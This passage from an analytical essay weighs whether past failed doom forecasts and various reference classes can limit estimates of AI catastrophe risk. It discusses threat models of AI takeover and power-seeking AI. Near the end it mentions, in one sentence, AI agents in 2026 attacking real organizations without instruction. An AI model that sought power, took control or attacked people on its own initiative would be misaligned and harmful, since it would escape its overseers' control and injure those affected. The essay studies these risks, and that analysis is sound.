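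We can find such omissions by starting with disasters instead of forecasts. The three deadliest since 1950 are probably AIDS, the Chinese famine and COVID-19. Experts had warned of a pandemic like COVID-19 in general terms, but hardly anyone outside China predicted the famine, and nobody forecast AIDS. This counts against the view that experts always exaggerate, since they gave almost no warning of the two worst disasters.

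### Which failures people remember

Books and articles record dramatic failures by famous people but leave out ordinary ones. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) cites a 1980s study in which 44% of students at the University of New Hampshire gave nuclear war by 2000 at least an even chance. Those students were as wrong as many of the experts, but no list of failed prophecies includes them. Without comparisons to non-experts, a mistake that was common at the time can look like a special weakness of experts.

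Lists of failed forecasts include some that did not fail. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 health and environmental alarms that critics had called false, most of them taken from a few critics' publications. They agreed that only four were false alarms: the 1976 swine flu, saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of corn. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

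They found four false alarms among the 88, but more may have been false. They counted an alarm as false only if a government had regulated the supposed danger, which excludes the false claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. They also required high confidence that the activity was harmless, which is rare. At the time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer. The first volume of the European series that includes their chapter made the opposite selection, covering only warnings that governments had ignored.

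People also remember false reassurances, including one that may never have been given. Many articles report that William Stewart, the US Surgeon General, said in the 1960s that it was time to "close the book on infectious diseases". *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* calls this an urban legend and traces its spread to newspaper articles from 1989, which later writers repeated without a citation. *Infectious disease emergence and global change*, a 2012 journal article, still presents the quotation as fact. Anyone using a list of bad forecasts should therefore find the original statement for each one.

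### Vague and exaggerated warnings

Vague warnings make a forecaster's record look better because nobody can mark them wrong. Rendall argues, much as Russell did in 1957, that nuclear war is all but inevitable in the long run unless international politics changes. He gives no deadline, so no number of peaceful years could refute him. His conclusion also fails if the annual risk shrinks fast enough. If it starts at 1% and falls by a fiftieth each year, the chance that a war ever happens is only about 39%. We can gauge how much vagueness has distorted a forecaster's record by counting how many of the warnings had a date and a measurable outcome.

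Forecasters who deliberately exaggerate look worse when someone scores their public statements. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine in 1989 that scientists who want public support have to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts, though he hoped they could be both effective and honest. Rendall recommends that experts stress the long-term inevitability of nuclear war instead of its low short-term probability, partly because this might get more public attention. This isn't dishonest, since he believes both claims, but a public record of such warnings will sound more alarming than the annual estimates behind them.

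Comparing public statements with private estimates can reveal exaggeration. In a 1976 memo on swine flu, for example, the US health secretary expressed far more confidence than many scientists did in private. If we score only the memo, we blame those scientists for confidence they didn't have. Public statements can also understate a danger, and Hansen and Tickner describe companies that recruited scientists to cast doubt on real hazards.

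### When a warning prevents the disaster

If people heed a warning and remove the threat, the forecast will later look like a false alarm. But people can defend almost any failed forecast of disaster by claiming that the warning prevented it, as Ehrlich's defenders did, so the claim needs evidence that the disaster would otherwise have occurred.

Strong evidence supports the warning about the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%, a larger loss than anyone had forecast there. Measurements from aircraft then showed that ozone was lowest where reactive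 chlorine was highest. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987, chlorine levels peaked in the 1990s, and Antarctic ozone has slowly begun to recover.

So the mechanism was known, some of the damage had already occurred, and the damage began to reverse after its cause declined. We wouldn't see this if the threat had been exaggerated. It is less certain how bad the damage would have become. A NASA team led by Paul Newman estimated in 2009 that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 without the restrictions. They assumed that CFC production would have grown by 3% a year, although American companies had already stopped using CFCs in most spray cans by the late 1970s.

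The year-2000 computer fault is a harder case. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs worldwide would cost $300 billion to $600 billion. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but the fault was real. Programs failed in tests when programmers set the clocks forward, and an unrepaired system in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

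However, Italy, Russia and other countries that had prepared much less also had few serious problems. If repairs alone had prevented a disaster, they should have suffered one. The comparison is imperfect because these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that American companies had already corrected. It still suggests that repairs prevented many local failures, and that the predicted collapse of power, banking and transport was unlikely even in countries that prepared less.

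Some forecasters can't cite prevention as an excuse, because they knew about the preventive work when they made their forecasts. In 1999 the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession caused by the Y2K bug at 70%. Companies had been fixing their systems for years by then, so his figure should have included the effect of that work. The world economy grew by more than 4% in 2000. Someone who had put the chance of a recession at 10% would have given a 90% chance of avoiding one, compared with Yardeni's 30%, so the result favors that person's forecast by three to one.

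Few of the earlier false alarms can be defended as well as the ozone warnings. Prevention doesn't explain the low death tolls from swine flu in 1976 or from variant CJD. The summits on nuclear security may have prevented an attack, but we can't observe what would have happened without them.

### When a near miss is an excuse

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Such cases suggest that peace was partly due to luck. Rendall compares it to a safe flight, which depends mostly on skill but partly on luck. He notes that wars between great powers used to happen about twice a century. At that rate, the chance of having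 none in the 81 years since 1945 would be about one in five.

A near miss can justify a forecast of serious risk without justifying near-certainty. If we accept Kennedy's higher figure, a 50% forecast of nuclear war in the 1960s was reasonable, but C. P. Snow's "certainty" that bombs would go off within ten years was still too strong. Even a 95% chance of war would require more than four crises as dangerous as the one over Cuba.

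A long series of near misses also limits how dangerous each one can have been. Suppose there have been ten since 1945, an invented number. If each had a 50% chance of causing a war, the chance of surviving all ten was one in 1,024. If each had a 5% chance, it was 60%. The annual risk is

near misses per year × chance that each one leads to war

which comes to 0.6% a year in the second case. Someone who cites many near misses as proof of danger should therefore accept a lower figure for each.

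People can also draw too much comfort from near misses. Rendall recounts that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA officials worried less about small flaws as flight after flight returned safely with them. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers said 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights before the accident were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

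A near miss is evidence for a forecast only if someone can estimate, independently of the forecast, how it might have ended. Otherwise, it is just an excuse. This estimate is possible for hurricanes. McQuaid and Schleifstein report that twelve major hurricanes hit Louisiana's coast in a century and that four of them badly flooded the New Orleans area, so a storm that narrowly misses the city is informative. Nobody has comparable figures for false missile warnings.

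Even with hurricanes, people can be too quick to excuse a failed forecast as a near miss. Katrina's center passed about 20 nautical miles east of downtown New Orleans, and Senator Joseph Lieberman told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that a direct hit would have killed 67,000 people. But the storm flooded most of the city, so for that estimate to be right, a slightly different path would have had to multiply the deaths almost fiftyfold. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed often said they had almost been right. To be consistent, experts whose forecasts succeeded should also consider how close they came to being wrong.

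### The observer selection effect

If a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this observer selection effect makes us underestimate the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

In their example, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period (P), and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (Q). Imagine 1,000 worlds like this. In 500 there is no eruption, and people survive. In the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive in only 50. Of the 550 worlds that still have people, 50 have an eruption in their past, or 9%. The true probability is 5.5 times as high as the share that survivors find. In general, the ratio is

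(1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor by which the historical record understates the risk of a catastrophe grows without limit as humanity's chance of surviving that catastrophe approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no grounds for confidence in estimates of how likely events are if they would certainly kill everyone. Evidence from elsewhere can avoid the problem. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk of an impact by counting asteroids in space instead of craters on Earth.

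Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He argues that humanity's long survival is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, and that this evidence cancels the bias. For example, if humanity has survived 11 periods with one eruption, the true probability of an eruption per period might be 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 281 times as likely at 1 in 11. Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely at 1 in 2. Together, the evidence favors 1 in 11, the observed frequency, by about 72 to 1.

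The formula for the whole record gives the same answer. If the probability of an eruption is p, the chance of k eruptions in n periods, all of which humanity survives, is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last term doesn't contain p, so the danger of each eruption doesn't affect which p fits best. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian has the same evidence about eruptions as we do, and Thomas sees no reason for our estimate to differ.

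*Against Anthropic Shadow* objects that the effect depends on an arbitrary choice of which observers to count and disappears under a rival method that gives more weight to worlds with more observers. Philosophers still disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. Thomas has the better argument, because the 5.5-fold correction leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides. But a short record is weak evidence about a rare event, with or without this effect.

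The dispute hardly matters for disasters that leave most people alive. If an event has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 99% chance of surviving it, the ratio is 1.005, so the supposed bias is half a percent. Famines, pandemics and most imaginable nuclear wars would leave plenty of people to record them. Survivorship bias therefore does not explain why the record contains no famine on the scale Ehrlich forecast.

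### Correcting a count for prevention

Suppose a researcher finds 20 forecasts of disaster, and two of the disasters happened. If warnings averted half of the true threats, the two that happened are the other half. There were then four true threats, so the share of forecasts that identified one rises from 10% to 20%, and the number of false alarms falls from 18 to 16. With a fraction a of true threats averted, the number of true threats is

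events that happened / (1 − a)

The table adds errors in how the researcher collected the forecasts.

| Assumption | True threats | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count as it stands | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Warnings averted half of the true threats | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| The same, and the list left out two disasters that were forecast and happened | 8 | 22 | 36% |
| Warnings averted half, and the list left out 20 forgotten false alarms | 4 | 40 | 10% |

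In the last row, the two corrections cancel exactly. Which row is most accurate depends on how the researcher found the forecasts, and few lists of failed prophecies include that information.

Whether to correct for prevention depends on the question. The 10% figure is right for estimating how often a forecast disaster happens when people respond as they usually do. For deciding whether to ignore a warning, 20% is better, because the averted disasters would have happened if everyone had ignored the warnings. Both figures are rough. With only two events in 20 forecasts, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 1% to 32%, which is much wider than the gap between 10% and 20%.

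## Does any reference class constrain AI risk estimates?

No set of past cases puts a defensible upper limit on estimates of AI risk. The proposed comparisons give figures from almost zero to 67%, and the ones with the best data have the least to do with AI. The failed prophecies of doom that critics most often compare with AI warnings don't rule out a 10% risk, because too few of them concerned a global catastrophe. Together, however, the comparisons make an estimate very close to zero hard to defend.

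### One event, many base rates

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who crashed is the base rate. But "similar" could mean drivers of the same age, in the same city or with the same car, and each choice gives a different rate. The reference class problem is that any case belongs to many classes with different base rates.

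The choice of reference class hardly matters for cars. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest it might change the estimate by 20%. The choice matters more in politics. They quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. An exit looked unprecedented in 2015, but it could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

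For AI, the choice of reference class can change the risk estimate more than a thousandfold. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gathers base rates for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within 50 years of its arrival. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic. The table gives his weighted average for each class.

| Reference class | Average rate |
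|---|---|
| Species that die out when a more capable species appears | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed able to cause extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI accidents so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% |

A reference class should pass four tests before anyone uses it to limit an estimate. Its cases should have come about through a causal process similar to the one being forecast. It should contain enough cases that are independent of one another. Someone should have fixed the membership rule before knowing the outcomes, since otherwise it is easy to pick the cases that give the answer one wants. Finally, it must be possible for a positive case to appear in the record, and human extinction can't because no one would be left to record it (an observer selection effect).

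New technologies can pass all four. Before physicists switched on powerful particle colliders, some people worried that a collision might create something that would destroy the Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) note in *Extinction of the human species* that cosmic rays often collide at much higher energies without disaster. The process is nearly the same, it has happened an enormous number of times, and astronomers could see a disaster on a distant star. Published risk estimates for one collider ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million. No candidate reference class for AI comes close to meeting this standard.

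### What a run of failures can rule out

If each of n independent forecasts has a probability p of coming true, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject a rate when the observed result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening under it. The number of failures this takes is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up.

| Rate to reject | Independent failures needed |
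|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, n failed warnings in a row rule out success rates above about 3/n. Five failures are enough to discredit the view that such warnings are usually right. Discrediting a claim of 5%, the LEAP experts' figure for 2100, takes 59, because a forecaster who says 5% already expects 19 in 20 such warnings to fail.

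All of this assumes that the forecasts are independent, but forecasts of catastrophe usually aren't. Suppose 29 failed forecasts rest on only four theories, about food, minerals, nuclear deterrence and influenza, and that forecasts resting on the same theory succeed or fail together. The list then contains four independent cases. At a true rate of 10%, the chance of four failures is 66%, so the list is no evidence against that rate. Four failures rule out only rates above 53%.

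Survey statisticians have a rough formula for partial dependence. If r is the correlation between any two outcomes, the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between forecasts is 0.2, 29 forecasts carry as much information as 4.4 independent ones, and 299 carry as much as 4.9. The effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is five here. A longer list of failed forecasts therefore helps constrain AI risk estimates only if it includes new kinds of danger.

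The next table applies the four tests to the main candidates.

| Class | Similar process? | Independent cases | Rule fixed in advance? | Could a positive be on record? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past predictions of doom | Mostly not | About three | No | Yes, except extinction | Below 63% |
| Events that killed a tenth of humanity | No | One | Yes | Yes | 7% by 2100, any cause |
| Dangerous new technologies | Partly | 7 to 81 | No | Not extinction | 0.6% to 6% over 50 years |
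| Natural extinction | No | Many species | Yes | Yes, for other species | At most 0.01% to 0.5% by 2100 |
| Displaced species | Disputed | One displacing species | No | Yes | 0.04% to 67% |
| Expert panels | Not applicable | Few | Yes | Not yet | 0.12% to 20% by 2100 |

### Past predictions of doom

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) asks why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilization. The essay grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately, but argues that the number of expected apocalypses and the similar way they spread suggest a common pattern. There may be such a pattern, but if people raise alarms whatever the evidence, an alarm gives us no reason to raise our estimate of the danger or to lower it to zero, and we should estimate the danger some other way.

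Most of the false alarms in the earlier domains don't belong in this class because they concerned much smaller events. The US health secretary expected a million American deaths from swine flu, Allison expected a nuclear attack on one country, and Yardeni expected a recession. Only three forecasts whose deadlines have passed plausibly involved the deaths of a tenth of humanity: Ehrlich's, the Paddocks' and Russell's. Even if we treat these forecasts as independent, although Ehrlich and the Paddocks shared a theory, three failures rule out only rates above 63% at which such forecasts come true.

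Including smaller or older fears gives a longer list but a worse comparison. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 notes that Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. The blogger's imagined skeptic also cites warnings that television would destroy people's ability to read and that machines would put textile workers out of work. The textile warning is an odd choice, since power looms did destroy the livelihoods of hand weavers. A list of foolish fears about technology contains no correct predictions only because its compiler leaves out the sensible fears.

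Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, chose a narrower class. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) describes AI doom forecasts as successors to *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*. Recht argues that in all three, someone extends an exponential curve until it ends in disaster. Computers, he says, then give the result an "illusory objectivity", and people without technical expertise lose their say in a decision that affects them.

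Recht has a point about the curves, since a smooth trend in AI performance could mislead people as the doomsday equation did. But he also puts climate models in this family, and their projections of average temperature have been fairly accurate. If the reference class is computer forecasts of exponential growth, its record is mixed.

Few AI risk estimates come from a simulation, either. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share Recht's distrust of the numbers, complain that XPT participants didn't use quantitative models, especially when considering how badly things might go once powerful AI existed. Their criticism and Recht's can't both apply to the same estimate.

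Recht also calls scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what technology companies are spending trillions of dollars to build. This argument has little to do with base rates, but if he is right, failed prophecies of famine are a poor comparison, because nobody in 1968 was spending money to cause a famine. Recht concludes that the technologists' desires "are what should scare us".

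### Past catastrophes and natural extinction

Probably only one event in the last thousand years killed a tenth of humanity within a few years: the Black Death of the mid-14th century. One event in a thousand years is a rate of 0.1% a year, which implies a 2.4% chance of another by 2050 and 7% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's experts gave a 4.2% chance by 2050 and 10% by 2100 for a catastrophe of that size from any cause. They were somewhat more pessimistic than this record, but a single event is weak evidence about the rate, and the 95% range for the chance by 2100 runs from about 0.2% to 34%.

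With so few events, the estimated rate also depends heavily on the definition. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 1% to 5% of humanity, which is too few to qualify. They also cite an estimate that epidemics after the arrival of Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. Those epidemics killed perhaps 55 million people, about a tenth of humanity, but took roughly a century. Allowing a century would raise the count from one event to two and double the estimated rate.

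This class passes more tests than most, but AI caused none of the events in it. Medieval Europeans, for example, died of a disease they didn't understand and couldn't treat. The 7% is a reasonable starting point for estimating the risk of catastrophe in general, but it doesn't settle how much AI will add to that risk.

The data on natural extinction are better. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is

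e^(−μt)

If the annual risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably also below 1 in 87,000, since a risk that high would have given humanity a one in ten chance. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the annual risk that gives a one in ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

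Over the 74 years to 2100, these bounds come to 0.5%, 0.09% and 0.009%. Extinction rates for other species are consistent with them. Mammal species have gone extinct at a rate of at most about 1.8 per million species-years, and the typical human-like species lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Data on other species also avoid the survivorship bias in most extinction estimates, because we can record their extinctions but could not have recorded our own.

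The 0.009% figure does not put a ceiling on AI risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and they offer no similar guarantee for nuclear weapons or other new dangers. For example, if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, Kennedy's estimate of at least a one in three chance of war over Cuba would put the risk in 1962 alone at more than four times their most cautious bound. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that even the natural risk may have changed, because modern civilization is fragile in ways that hunter-gatherer societies were not.

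### Dangerous new technologies

AI fits most naturally into the class of inventions that might have seemed capable of causing extinction. None has done so, and Freitas-Groff estimates the rate from this run of zeros with the formula

1 / (2 + 2n)

where n is the number of inventions. It comes from a standard statistical assumption about rates nobody knows anything about. His results imply that he counted about 81 individual inventions, or nine broad categories of them. On another definition he counted about seven. The formula gives 0.6%, 5% and 6% respectively.

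The estimate depends on how finely one divides the history of technology. Counting each kind of nuclear bomb as a separate invention lowers it, even though doing so adds no new information about bombs. Freitas-Groff included inventions if he could think of a way they might cause extinction, and another researcher could easily come up with a longer or shorter list.

The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. With no inventions at all, the formula gives 50%, which few people would accept as the chance that the first dangerous invention destroys humanity. Someone who started at 1%, and gave that figure the same weight as the formula gives 50%, would end at 0.1% after nine harmless categories, while the formula gives 5%. Freitas-Groff thinks his figures are too high for this reason and suggests treating them as an upper bound, but they are one only for someone who thinks AI is a typical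 member of the class.

He also calculated the rate at which a run of zeros would have only a 1% chance. That rate is about 6% for the 81 inventions but 40% for the nine categories. If we count categories, the history of technology can't exclude even quite extreme estimates of AI risk.

### Displaced species and societies

People who worry about AI often compare humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a cleverer species. Freitas-Groff looked at what happened to large animals when humans arrived on their continents. He divided the figure for humans by the number of great ape or primate species, since he knew of no extinctions caused by the others.

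| Animals at risk | Humans only | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genera of large animals, after humans arrived | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| Species of large animals, after humans arrived | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 1,500, even though both concern the same displacing species. Choosing between the columns requires deciding whether superhuman AI would be to us as humans were to the mammoth, or as gorillas are to their neighbors. The two sides disagree mostly about this, so the reference class can't settle their argument. Freitas-Groff quotes a related point from Carlsmith, that chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

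The extinction rate also depends on which species are counted. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* estimates that about 543 of the 29,400 vertebrate species it covered, or fewer than 2%, have disappeared since 1900. If the species now closest to extinction die out by 2050, the total will be 1,058, or 3.6%. Species would then have disappeared at 117 times the natural rate, but the losses would still be far below those among large animals.

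Human societies are an even harder reference class to count. The indigenous population of the Americas collapsed after contact with a technologically stronger society, but Japan and Ethiopia met such societies in the 19th century and stayed independent. Disease caused most of the deaths in the Americas, and the AI equivalent is unclear. Freitas-Groff considered using a projection that 90% of minority languages will disappear, but left it out because speakers of a dying language mostly join another society and survive.

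The species comparison suggests that extinction may not be the most likely bad outcome, since more species have lost land and resources to humans than have died out because of them. Using this and other reference classes, Freitas-Groff estimates that AI would come to control an expected 5% to 60% of humanity's resources, compared with an extinction risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 by 2070. He expects the probability of an existential catastrophe to lie between these two ranges because the term also covers a permanent loss of control. His figures are not always consistent. For example, he gives the 50-year average for the species class as 6.7% in one place and 8.2% in another.

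### Expert panels

Expert panels' estimates are opinions about a single event, not base rates, though they are sometimes used that way. Surveying more people does not add cases to a reference class. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. Many of those researchers had read the same arguments.

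Panels also disagree too much to set a limit. In the XPT, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* covers 22 participants who already disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The choice of panel can therefore change the estimate by a factor of about 170.

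Past panel forecasts, scored against what happened, would be a more useful reference class. But hardly any panels have given probabilities for catastrophes by dates that have now passed. Lugar's survey is one of the few. None of the attacks on its list happened, but that is not surprising even if his respondents' median estimates were right.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished the inside view, in which a forecaster thinks through the details of the case at hand, from the outside view, in which the forecaster starts from statistics on similar cases. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for two decades about whether an outside view of advanced AI is possible.

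Hanson proposed a reference class in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). He counted four earlier occasions when growth suddenly became much faster: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred from their timing that another such change would be substantially overdue within a century, and that the economy might then double every week to month. He also argued that pioneers had gained less of an advantage each time, partly because knowledge spread more easily. Britain began the Industrial Revolution, for example, but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson therefore expected the next change to cause only moderate inequality, and did not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world.

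Yudkowsky (2005) had already rejected this approach in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He argued that an outside view needs nearly independent cases from the same process, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding on the answer. Hanson replied that the research on outside views did not restrict them to nearly independent cases from the same process.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky used students' homework to show when past cases can predict a new one. Students who expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, and they would have predicted this correctly if they had recalled their previous essays. That works because the new essay is much like the earlier ones. He argued that self-improving AI is not like farming in this way. He called the exchange of rival analogies "reference class tennis". If forced to choose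 an analogy, he would compare AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on as before will look far too cautious.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to stop anyone from making further arguments. He saw the two views as ends of a continuum, and thought Yudkowsky relied on abstractions that nobody had tested well, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

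Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's reference class does well on the four tests. Hanson has four cases and Yudkowsky two, and both chose their cases knowing how they turned out. Hanson's class also contains a counterexample to his reassurance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction, so one of his four transitions was a disaster for our closest relatives. He could fairly answer that farming and industry are more recent and more relevant, but that would leave him with only two cases.

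Yudkowsky is right that an outside view this weak doesn't justify ignoring the specific arguments about AI. But he also recommended using causal reasoning to make "weak, vague predictions", and the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a stronger prediction than that rule allows.

Hanson's later argument is better because he splits the scenario into parts that do have precedents. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he puts the chance of a sudden AI takeover at much less than 1%. The scenario requires a technological advance that is large and sudden, improves many kinds of abilities, and stays secret within one project for a long time. Each of these features is rare in the history of technology. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%.

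Hanson's multiplication shows that one story is unlikely, but a catastrophe may not need all three of that story's conditions. Carlsmith was also uneasy about detailed scenarios. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he wrote that his own argument felt like "a very specific way things could go". He says he tried "hazily" to allow for this in his probabilities. But he pointed out that AI systems could seek power and cause a catastrophe without all of his premises being true, so his total was a lower bound on that risk. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10% by 2070.

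### Can anyone justify a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class can constrain estimates of AI risk. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and all of them fail for AI.

Inductive estimates start from past cases, but no past case resembles extinction by AI closely enough to base an estimate on. Deductive estimates start from a theory. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk this way because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how people will govern AI. That leaves subjective judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the published forecasts little more than speculation that anyone might offer. Scribner likewise writes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

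They argue that a good track record can't make a subjective estimate reliable, because it doesn't show whether the forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from log scores that the first is better, and about a trillion from Brier scores.

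Those numbers are so large mainly because only one in a hundred questions in the example concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. The task would be much easier if every question did. Suppose each event has a one in a million chance and the second forecaster says 1% every time. Then 299 independent non-events would be enough to reject the 1%. Exaggeration of rare risks can be detected, but only with hundreds of comparable questions, which nobody has for AI catastrophes.

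They also advised anyone who must use the estimates to trust superforecasters over AI experts. The XPT questions that have resolved since then don't support this, because the two groups scored about equally overall and the experts did better on the AI questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about policy is harder to accept than their criticism of the risk estimates. They want governments to choose measures that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. A reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also make sense if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable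 political principle, but it doesn't help a government estimate the danger.

A government that refuses to put a number on the risk still treats it as large or small when it decides whether to act. Describing a risk in words can also be worse than giving a rough number. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but they told Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he apparently took to mean better odds (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

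Mellers and colleagues also show that people can forecast some events that seem unique. In the tournaments that produced the superforecasters, the training taught participants to consider several reference classes before the details of a case, and to average multiple estimates. The combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. But one of the events they forecast was Russia's 2012 presidential election, which is much more ordinary than the arrival of superhuman AI.

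### Combining weak classes

The same advice suggests pooling the weak classes instead of choosing one, which the forum post *Model Combination and Adjustment* discusses. Freitas-Groff did this for extinction within 50 years. The arithmetic mean of his classes was about 4%, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the figures and takes a root, was about 0.03%. Low figures pull down the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the high figures. With two classes at 10% and 0.001%, for example, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%.

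The arithmetic mean is the better choice here. The geometric kind can work well for combining several people's noisy estimates of one quantity, and the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the forecasting tournaments, used a version of it. But someone who doesn't know which class AI belongs to has a different problem, which calls for weighting each class's rate by the probability that it is the right one:

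P(extinction) = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

No term in this sum can be negative, so each class sets a minimum for the total. Someone who gives the species comparison a 20% weight, at Freitas-Groff's 6.7%, can't consistently estimate a total risk below 1.3%. To stay under 1%, they must give it a weight below 15%. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, so their estimate is consistent with only a modest weight on the species comparison. However, the 6.7% is a doubtful average, and using the primate column of the earlier table instead would give a much lower minimum.

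The sum caps the risk estimate only for people who are already confident in a reference class. Someone 90% sure that AI belongs with asteroids, where the risk is 0.005%, could still reach a total of 10% if they were certain of doom in the other 10% of cases. To get below 1%, they would need either more confidence in the asteroid comparison or an argument about AI itself that lowers the risk in the remaining cases.

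## How does AI differ from the earlier cases?

Most claimed differences between AI and the earlier cases raise the estimated risk, but none shows that a catastrophe is likely. AI risk has fewer automatic checks than shortages of food or metals had. Recent expert panels have underestimated AI's progress, and in 2026, AI agents attacked real organizations without being told to. However, several warnings about AI's effects on society have already proved too pessimistic.

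| Claimed difference | Famine | Resources | Nuclear weapons | Pandemics | Effect on an AI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
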